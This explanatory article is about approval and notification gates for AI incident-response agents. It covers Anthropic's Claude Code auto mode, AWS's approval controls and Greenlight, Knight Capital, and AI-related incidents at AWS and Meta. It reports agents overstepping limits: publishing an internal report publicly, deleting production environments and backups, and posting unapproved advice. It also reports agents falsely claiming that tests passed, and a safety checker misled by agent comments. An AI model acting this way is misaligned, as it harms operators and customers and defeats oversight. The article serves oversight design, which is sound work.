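The default is wrong for many messages that leave the team. A needless restart may cause a minute of downtime, but nobody can recall an email that wrongly tells 50,000 customers that their data has leaked. A log extract posted in a large chat channel may contain passwords or customers' names. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A program that checks Claude's actions blocked the attempt.

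Some engineers already check messages more closely than code. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one, Kai, who lets Claude Code work without approval prompts on everything he writes. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he turns the prompts back on and checks each review himself.

For the online shop, a sensible policy would let the agent post in the incident channel and page the on-call engineer, with limits on how often it pages. It would require the agent to ask before emailing customers or the whole company, and deny it access to public sites. Tool access policies apply per tool, so a team that uses the same email tool for colleagues and customers would probably need a hook that checks the recipient.

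### AWS: approval for each change

The AWS agent could only read data until 25 August 2026, when AWS added "directed actions", which change a customer's systems. Takayama (2026) tested them that week and explains the controls in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*.

The customer first gives the agent a role, a set of permissions in the customer's account. The ready-made version in AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) allows nearly every operation outside nine services that manage accounts, identities and access. That is very broad, but the role is only a ceiling. When the agent wants to change something, its run pauses and an operator approves or rejects that operation. After an approval, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation on the approved resource. AWS also keeps a list of supported operations, and the credentials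 cannot include anything else. An operation therefore has to pass every one of these conditions:

permitted = allowed by the role ∩ on AWS's supported list ∩ approved by the operator

The agent also refuses some operations even when the role allows them and the operator approves. It will not delete resources such as servers or databases, change the boundaries that limit its own permissions, or pass a role to another service, which could give that service more access than the operator intended. Operators must use their own credentials to delete resources.

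According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, each decision an operator makes applies only to one request and one paused call, so approving a restart tonight does not authorise another one tomorrow.

These layers can also block a good repair. Takayama deleted a firewall rule so that an application could no longer reach its database. The agent diagnosed the fault and proposed restoring the rule, but it could not do so. The role allowed the operation, but AWS's supported list did not include it. In a second test, with a missing network route, the agent restored the route after Takayama asked it to carry out its plan and clicked Approve. A team should try its most common repairs before an incident to find out whether any are unsupported.

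As of December 2026, AWS still states that nothing runs until the operator approves it, but this applies to changes. The agent starts investigating when a ticket or alarm arrives. AWS's *Autonomous incident response* describes how the agent posts findings in the original ticket and notifies Slack when it links two incidents, with no approval step. A person has to open a case to bring in AWS's own support engineers. Both providers let their agents notify a customer's staff without approval.

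### What a Greenlight proof covers

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a preview service that could reduce the number of approvals. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the service responds to a complaint that agents spend their time waiting for people. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a language model drafts policies from material the team selects, such as runbooks, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then checks the drafts with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out whether a statement follows from a set of rules and facts. It flags conflicting rules and ways an agent could exceed its approved access. Before approving a new rule, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. A gateway outside the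 agent then checks every call and denies access to any tool the team has not listed.

Suppose the shop's rule is that the agent may restart a service only after a recorded approval for that service. Testing would try some sequences of tool calls to see whether any broke the rule. Automated reasoning looks for a violation among all the sequences its model of the system can represent. It might find that the agent can get approval for the accounting service and then use a general "run script" tool to restart the order service. If it proves that no sequence in the model breaks the rule, that result does not depend on how the agent reasons or whether it reads a misleading log message.

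The proof depends on its assumptions, and CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese-language report, quotes the analyst Frank Dickson on several of them. The analysis assumes that tools report truthfully what they did, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling. The permission check applies to the gateway the customer names and does not rule out access through a different one. Some questions have no conclusive answer.

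The proof also cannot show that the rules are correct, only that they are consistent, as Dickson points out. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) similarly warns that a related product's results depend on how well the customer defines the policy. "Page someone when more than 1.44% of orders fail" is precise enough to check, but much of an on-call engineer's judgement is more like "Page someone if it looks serious", which is too vague to check.

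Like the confidence thresholds in the Techstrong.ai gate, a gateway can block a tool call but cannot make the agent send a page. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), a repost of an AWS article about the gateway's policies, explains that a team can require steps to follow a set order. The shop could therefore forbid a restart unless the agent has already paged someone. But an agent that wrongly decides the alert is harmless skips both the restart and the page without breaking any rule, so the shop still needs the timers and forced pages from the earlier gate design. The team also has to put the pager on the list of permitted tools, or the gateway will block the agent when it tries to page someone.

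*AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for Greenlight by saying that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps. The exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, if the errors are independent and a single one ruins the task. Greenlight can stop only errors that break a rule, so it would not stop an agent from restarting the wrong server with valid approval. If half the errors broke a rule and Greenlight stopped them all, the error rate would fall to 0.05% and 61% of tasks would finish without an error.

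### People who approve without reading

An approval gate works only if the person considers the request. USENIX's slides contain no original data on rubber-stamping, but Anthropic has since published measurements for the permission prompts in Claude Code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, the rate was 97%. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* concludes from the 93% figure that the person in the loop is not working as a safety control. The rate alone cannot show that, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve.

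Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. While the testers worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

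The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had little consequence for them. An on-call engineer is responsible for the system she is about to change and may see only one request in a night, so she might review it more carefully, but she may also have just woken up. Nobody has run this experiment on engineers answering pages. Anthropic sells the product that did better, although the gap is too large for modest bias to explain.

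The most direct response is for companies to ask for approval less often. Constant prompts also tempt people to remove the approval gate, and 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. That may be a better use of their attention, but it requires someone to be awake and watching.

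Microsoft suggests starting in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the types of action the team always approves. But a team that never reads the requests also always approves them. If one proposal in ten is wrong and engineers catch 13.6% of the wrong ones, they will still approve 98.6% of all proposals. Before removing a gate, a team should check what happened after each approved action, because the approval rate is a poor measure of whether the actions were right.

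A second model can check actions in place of a person, but it may miss some that it should block. In Anthropic's tests on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, auto mode's checker missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier. The checker hands over to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is attached to the session, the software ends it. If the agent is handling an outage overnight, the end of the session should trigger a page.

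Better information in the approval request may also help. AWS shows operators the exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, and Azure's restart request includes a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Many of the plan rejections were probably about preferences rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read plans.

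A persuasive explanation can also mislead the reader. Anthropic hides Claude's comments from the checker so that they cannot lead it to approve something dangerous, and found that the checker performed worse when its input included those comments and the results of tool calls. An engineer deciding on a repair usually reads this kind of explanation, so she should also get the graph or query behind it, as Kiro's engineers do, to judge the evidence for herself.

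Approval requests also need an expiry time, like the one in Elastic's example, so that nobody approves a change based on stale evidence. AWS's agent checks that an action is safe just before running it, which should catch some outdated requests. But neither provider's description of its approval step includes a time limit or a next person to ask, so a team has to find out what happens to old requests and add its own timer if necessary.

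Finally, a company can base its approval rules on how easy an action is to reverse. Claude Code's auto mode lets Claude read files without a check, and also edit files inside a project, because version control keeps the old copies. Riskier commands go to the checker. AWS goes further by not letting its agent delete resources. This is the best protection against a half-asleep approver, because approving a request cannot cause a deletion.

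Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite a catch rate of 13.6%. Such changes are rare, so a person can give each one more attention. A drill like the one that tests how engineers read an agent's diagnosis can show whether reviewers give that attention.

### A memory leak at 3 AM

A memory leak is a fault that makes a program keep taking memory without releasing it, until none is left and the program crashes. Restarting the program frees the memory, but the leak then starts again.

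Suppose the shop's accounting service reaches 85% of its memory at 03:00 and uses another percentage point every two minutes, so it will crash at 03:30. No orders are failing yet. The alert opens a low-urgency incident, which starts the agent but doesn't phone anyone. The agent finds the leak by 03:08 and concludes that the service needs a restart.

| Step | Azure, Autonomous plan (the default) | Azure, Review plan | AWS Ops Agent |
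|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00: incident opens | a response plan starts the agent; no phone rings | the same | a ticket or webhook starts the agent; no phone rings |
| 03:00–03:08: investigation | the agent works without asking | the same | the same, with findings posted in the ticket |
| 03:08: restart | the agent decides | an SRE Agent Administrator decides | an operator asks for the repair and approves it |
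| Who learns of it | the team gets a report after the restart | whoever sees the request | whoever sees the ticket or channel |
| No answer by 03:30 | not applicable | the service crashes | the service crashes |

With the Autonomous plan, the agent restarts the service at 03:08, and customers lose service for 30 to 60 seconds. If each restart brings memory down to 40%, the alert fires again 90 minutes later, and the agent restarts the service at 04:46, 06:24 and 08:02. By 09:00, the four restarts have caused two to four minutes of downtime without waking anyone. That is 5% to 9% of the shop's monthly error budget.

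With the Review plan or the AWS agent, the result depends on how the approval request reaches people. If it sits in a chat channel, the service crashes at 03:30 and every order fails. The burn-rate alert pages the engineer one to two minutes later, she gets to her computer and approves the restart, and orders resume at about 03:40. That outage uses 23% of the monthly error budget. If the request goes out as a page at 03:08, she can approve the restart by 03:18, and customers lose at most a minute of service. She can then look for the release that introduced the leak and roll it back.

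For this fault, the Autonomous plan works better than an approval request that nobody sees, because a restart is quick and does little harm if unnecessary. This assumes the restart does not lose orders the service holds in memory. A restart also erases the evidence of which part of the program is leaking memory, so the agent should save a copy of the memory first.

Under the Autonomous plan, the fault also waits until morning for a person to look at it, though nobody chose that delay. Waiting is reasonable after one restart but doubtful after two, since the leak might speed up or spread to other services. A simple alert rule outside the agent could count restarts and page the engineer at the second one, at 04:46.

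## Three incidents: Knight Capital, an AWS outage and a post at Meta

The shop's overnight restarts are invented, but gates have been missing or failed in real cases, according to public accounts. At the stockbroker Knight Capital in 2012, software sent warnings that nobody acted on. At AWS in December 2025, engineers reportedly let an AI tool change a live system without a second person's review. At Meta in March 2026, an agent posted advice that its user had not approved. The evidence for Knight is the strongest because a regulator investigated and published detailed findings. The other two accounts come from news reports based on unnamed or internal sources and from the companies' replies.

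### Ninety-seven emails before the market opened

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, describes Knight's failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in an order router, a program that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

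In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. On that server, the flag still started Power Peg, which no longer had a mechanism to stop it.

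| Time on 1 August 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | an internal system starts emailing a group of staff about the error |
| 9:30 | the market opens, after 97 of these emails |
| from 9:30 | the eighth server sends child orders without stopping |
| about 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed such messages to be alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the cause.

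In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and $3.15 billion of unintended sales, on which it lost more than $460 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

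### The page that Knight needed

Knight's software detected the fault 89 minutes before the market opened and sent emails about it. Knight lacked a notification gate to decide that this message, unlike the others of its type, needed someone's immediate attention. The emails went to a group, so no one person had to acknowledge them, and they were not escalated when no one did. The SEC concluded that including the messages in Knight's system monitoring could have prevented the losses.

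Paging someone for every message of this type might not have worked for long. The SEC does not say how many were sent on a normal day, but if there were many, engineers would soon have ignored the pages too. A better rule would page someone when the same error about the order router appeared ten times in ten minutes. If the 97 emails were evenly spaced, that rule would have fired at about 8:09. An escalation policy that moved to the next person after five minutes without a response could have paged four people by 8:24.

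The page would also have needed more than the email's text. "Power Peg disabled" sounds reassuring, since Knight wanted Power Peg disabled, and an engineer who joined after 2003 might never have heard of it. A useful page would have included the facts that the error was new and that Knight had just changed the router's code. The next step would have been to compare the code on the eight servers, which a short script or a read-only agent can do quickly.

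If the engineer had not found the cause in time, she could have asked to keep the router disconnected when the market opened. That would have cost Knight some business, but far less than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The deadline for paging her should be set by counting back from the market's opening, as with the disk that was about to fill.

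### Why a page at 9:31 would have been too late

Senior staff noticed unusual positions building up in one of Knight's accounts when the market opened, so a page at that point would have added little. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The tool displaying the positions sent no automated alerts and did not show the limit, so the person watching had to know it. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy.

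If the positions built up evenly and all passed through that account, they exceeded $2 million in less than a second. If an engineer had taken five minutes to acknowledge a page, about $740 million more would have accumulated. At that speed, only an automatic stop could have helped. Knight had one for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router.

An automatic stop changes a live system without the human approval that a gate would normally require. It is justified here because an unnecessary stop delays some customers' orders, while failing to stop when needed can bankrupt the firm. People at the company can agree on the limit in advance and let software enforce it.

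### The repair that made it worse

Knight also lacked an approval gate for the installation. It had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the servers, and the SEC concluded that such a check could have revealed the missed server. The check is easy, because the reviewer only has to confirm that all eight servers hold the same code.

Knight's next mistake would have been harder to catch. While the router was sending unwanted orders, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

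Undoing the latest release is often the right first repair, and an approver with a minute to decide would probably have agreed to it. But Knight had changed both the code and the orders, and the staff undid only the code. A request for approval should name anything else that changed with the release. The staff could also have removed the code from one server first and watched its output, although even that test would have been expensive while Knight was losing $10 million a minute.

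Nobody at Knight used a language model, but an agent could easily make the same repair, because its instructions would probably be to look for recent changes and undo them. A check after repairing the first server, with an automatic halt if the number of orders rose, would limit the damage whether a person or an agent had chosen the repair.

Knight had also had a warning the year before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for trying only to prevent the same error from happening again, without considering whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

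### What happened at AWS, and what Amazon disputes

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported an AWS outage that involved Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers let Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a system customers use was interrupted for 13 hours. These accounts do not mention the Kiro team's triage agent, which has read-only credentials.

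Amazon responded with a blog post, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, and its spokespeople gave statements to several news outlets. Amazon's account and the Financial Times's differ on some points and leave others unresolved.

| Question | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| How long was the interruption? | 13 hours | "brief", with no figure |
| What did it affect? | a system used by customers | only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions |
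| What was the cause? | Kiro's decision to delete and recreate the environment | user error: a misconfigured role gave an engineer more access than expected |
| Did the use of AI matter? | the outages were "entirely foreseeable", a senior employee said | a coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could cause the same problem |
| Was there a second AWS outage? | yes, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | no |

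On the second outage, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had acknowledged an incident but said it did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

Amazon accepts that an interruption occurred in December, that AI tools were involved, and that the engineer had too much access. It does not say in its blog post whether Kiro deleted anything. It says no customers contacted it about the interruption, but this is weak evidence that the outage was short or harmless, since people may not check their cloud spending every day. If the service was down for the full 13 hours, it would have used 18 months of error budget at a 99.9% availability target.

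The two explanations of the cause are compatible, because the misconfigured role allowed the deletion and Kiro chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage. But a company that gives an agent its user's permissions also relies on the agent to use them as carefully as the user would.

### Which approval was missing at AWS

The change should have had two approvals. Amazon says that, by default, Kiro asks its user for authorisation before taking any action. The Financial Times' sources said a second person would normally also have to approve such changes. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) describes the requirement as sign-off from two people, which Kiro could avoid because it had its operator's permissions.

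It is not public whether the engineers had turned off Kiro's approval requests or had approved the deletion themselves. If they had turned the requests off, a rule that users cannot change would have helped. If they had approved the deletion without understanding its effect, they needed a clearer request or a second reviewer.

A clear request would have included the environment's name, the fact that it was in production, and a warning that Cost Explorer would be unavailable until Kiro had rebuilt the environment. A reviewer would then have had good reason to refuse, or at least to ask how long the rebuilding would take. The same plan, described as "recreate the environment to fix the configuration", would have been much easier to approve.

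Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The review could have exposed the misconfigured role if the reviewer had compared its permissions with what the engineer needed. But a colleague who approves an engineer's access for the afternoon may never review a deletion that Kiro then makes. AWS's newer operations agent avoids this gap by requesting approval for each change.

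A notification gate would probably have made less difference. An alert that Kiro was about to delete an environment would have helped only if Kiro had waited for someone to object. An alert after the deletion could have brought an engineer in sooner, but neither account gives the time AWS noticed the fault. If the on-call engineer knew within minutes, most of the 13 hours went into restoring the service, and a faster page would have saved little time.

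### An answer nobody had approved

The Information first reported the incident at Meta, drawing on internal communications and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer in the forum without the engineer's approval.

A second employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, Meta staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent's reply was meant only for the engineer who requested it, though it is unclear whether the engineer planned to post it later.

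Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest grade. At PagerDuty, SEV-1 is the highest grade, so a company that copied another's notification gate could assign the wrong urgency to every serious fault.

Meta confirmed the incident and told reporters that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. A Meta spokesperson said the agent had taken no action apart from answering a question. A footer identified the answer as automated, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. In the spokesperson's view, the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or made other checks.

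That defence describes the mechanism accurately, and the mechanism is why the case matters for gate design. The agent didn't need permission to change the data controls, because an employee who had that permission made the change for it. Where agents can send messages without approval, as Azure's can, an instruction to change a live system can be treated as a harmless message, and the person who follows it may assume somebody has already checked it.

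### Where a gate could have stopped the exposure

An approval gate on the post would have shown the engineer the answer before anyone else could use it. Whether the engineer would have caught the error depends on how well they knew the system. Someone who had asked an agent because the question was unfamiliar might have found the wrong answer convincing and posted it anyway.

A notification gate could have sent the answer to the engineer alone, as intended. A larger audience raises the risk because bad advice does harm if even one reader follows it. Suppose each person with the same problem has a 5% chance of following a wrong answer without checking it. The chance of harm is then 5% if one such person reads the answer, but 64% if 20 read it and decide independently.

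The footer was a weaker protection because it identified the author as a machine but could not show which part of the answer was wrong. A more useful label would show whether the proposed steps would change who could see the data.

The most reliable place for an approval gate was just before the second employee's change took effect. Software could have checked whether the change gave more people access to sensitive data and, if so, required approval from the data's owner. This would have worked whether the advice came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. The public accounts do not describe what checks Meta already had at that point, so one may have existed and failed.

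A notification gate could also have shortened the exposure by paging someone when the number of people with access to user data suddenly increased, which is a measurable sign of a security breach. Meta has not disclosed how it discovered the exposure or how much of the two hours passed before anyone knew. If an alert had fired within a minute and an engineer had reversed the change within 20 minutes, most of the exposure would have been avoided.

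### Advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon's online shop had a similar case in the same month. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one, shoppers could not check out or see their account details or product prices for six hours.

Amazon says only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say which incident it was. It attributes the scale of the damage to its own systems, which let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have. It also says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

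The tool was presumably replying to the engineer who had asked, so an approval gate on posting would not have stopped its answer. A date on the source might have helped, because the engineer would have had a reason to check advice from a wiki page nobody had edited for three years. Amazon has since updated its internal guidance.

Accounts differ on whether Amazon also changed its approval rules. Fortune (2026) describes an email, first reported by the Financial Times, in which a senior vice president planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Roytburg cites documents obtained by CNBC in which the same executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

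A rule of the reported kind could miss changes that an engineer makes by reading an agent's advice and then typing the commands herself. She may not think of such a change as AI-assisted, and software may have no record that she asked the agent. A rule based on what the change could break does not depend on her to report where the idea came from, and it would also have applied to the technician at Knight.

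### What collections of incidents can show

Several organisations collect reports of harm caused by AI systems. The largest collection about companies' own systems comes from Cyera, a vendor of data-security software. Cyera started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to businesses (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*). In 188 of those, an AI system did damage with no attacker involved.

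The damage varied across the cases. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, deleted the production database and then its backups within seconds. Other agents ran up large cloud bills, posted internal information to the wrong audience, or reported that tests had passed although the code was broken. False reports of success are especially relevant to on-call work, because an engineer who is told that a repair succeeded may stop working on the problem before it is fixed.

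The counts are less reliable. Cyera's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 rather than 188, so some cases may appear twice. The text gives 65 cases of deletion and 19 of financial harm, while the chart gives 69 and 10. Cyera used a language model to clean and group the reports before people reviewed them. It also sells the kind of control it recommends. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that the collection favours incidents dramatic enough to become public.

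Some accounts of the AWS outage present a disputed claim as fact. Halamish and Tokarev write that an agent decided to delete part of a production environment, and do not mention Amazon's denial. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor run by the OECD, states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes". It includes Amazon's explanation but still treats the disputed account as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) is worded more carefully. It puts "reportedly" before the main claims, summarises Amazon's reply and notes that the date is approximate.

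The account of Kiro's deletion in these three entries traces back to the Financial Times' unnamed sources, so the entries don't confirm it independently. Cyera also draws on both of the other collections. A team therefore can't estimate how often agents cause outages just by adding up the entries. It would also need to know how many tasks agents completed without causing harm.

None of Cyera's categories covers an agent that detected a fault and failed to alert anyone. Such a case would probably be reported publicly as an ordinary outage, if at all, because customers would see only that the service was down. Knight's 97 emails became public because a regulator had the power to demand the firm's records. If an agent wrongly dismisses an alert, the only evidence may be in the company's own logs, provided the agent recorded its decision.
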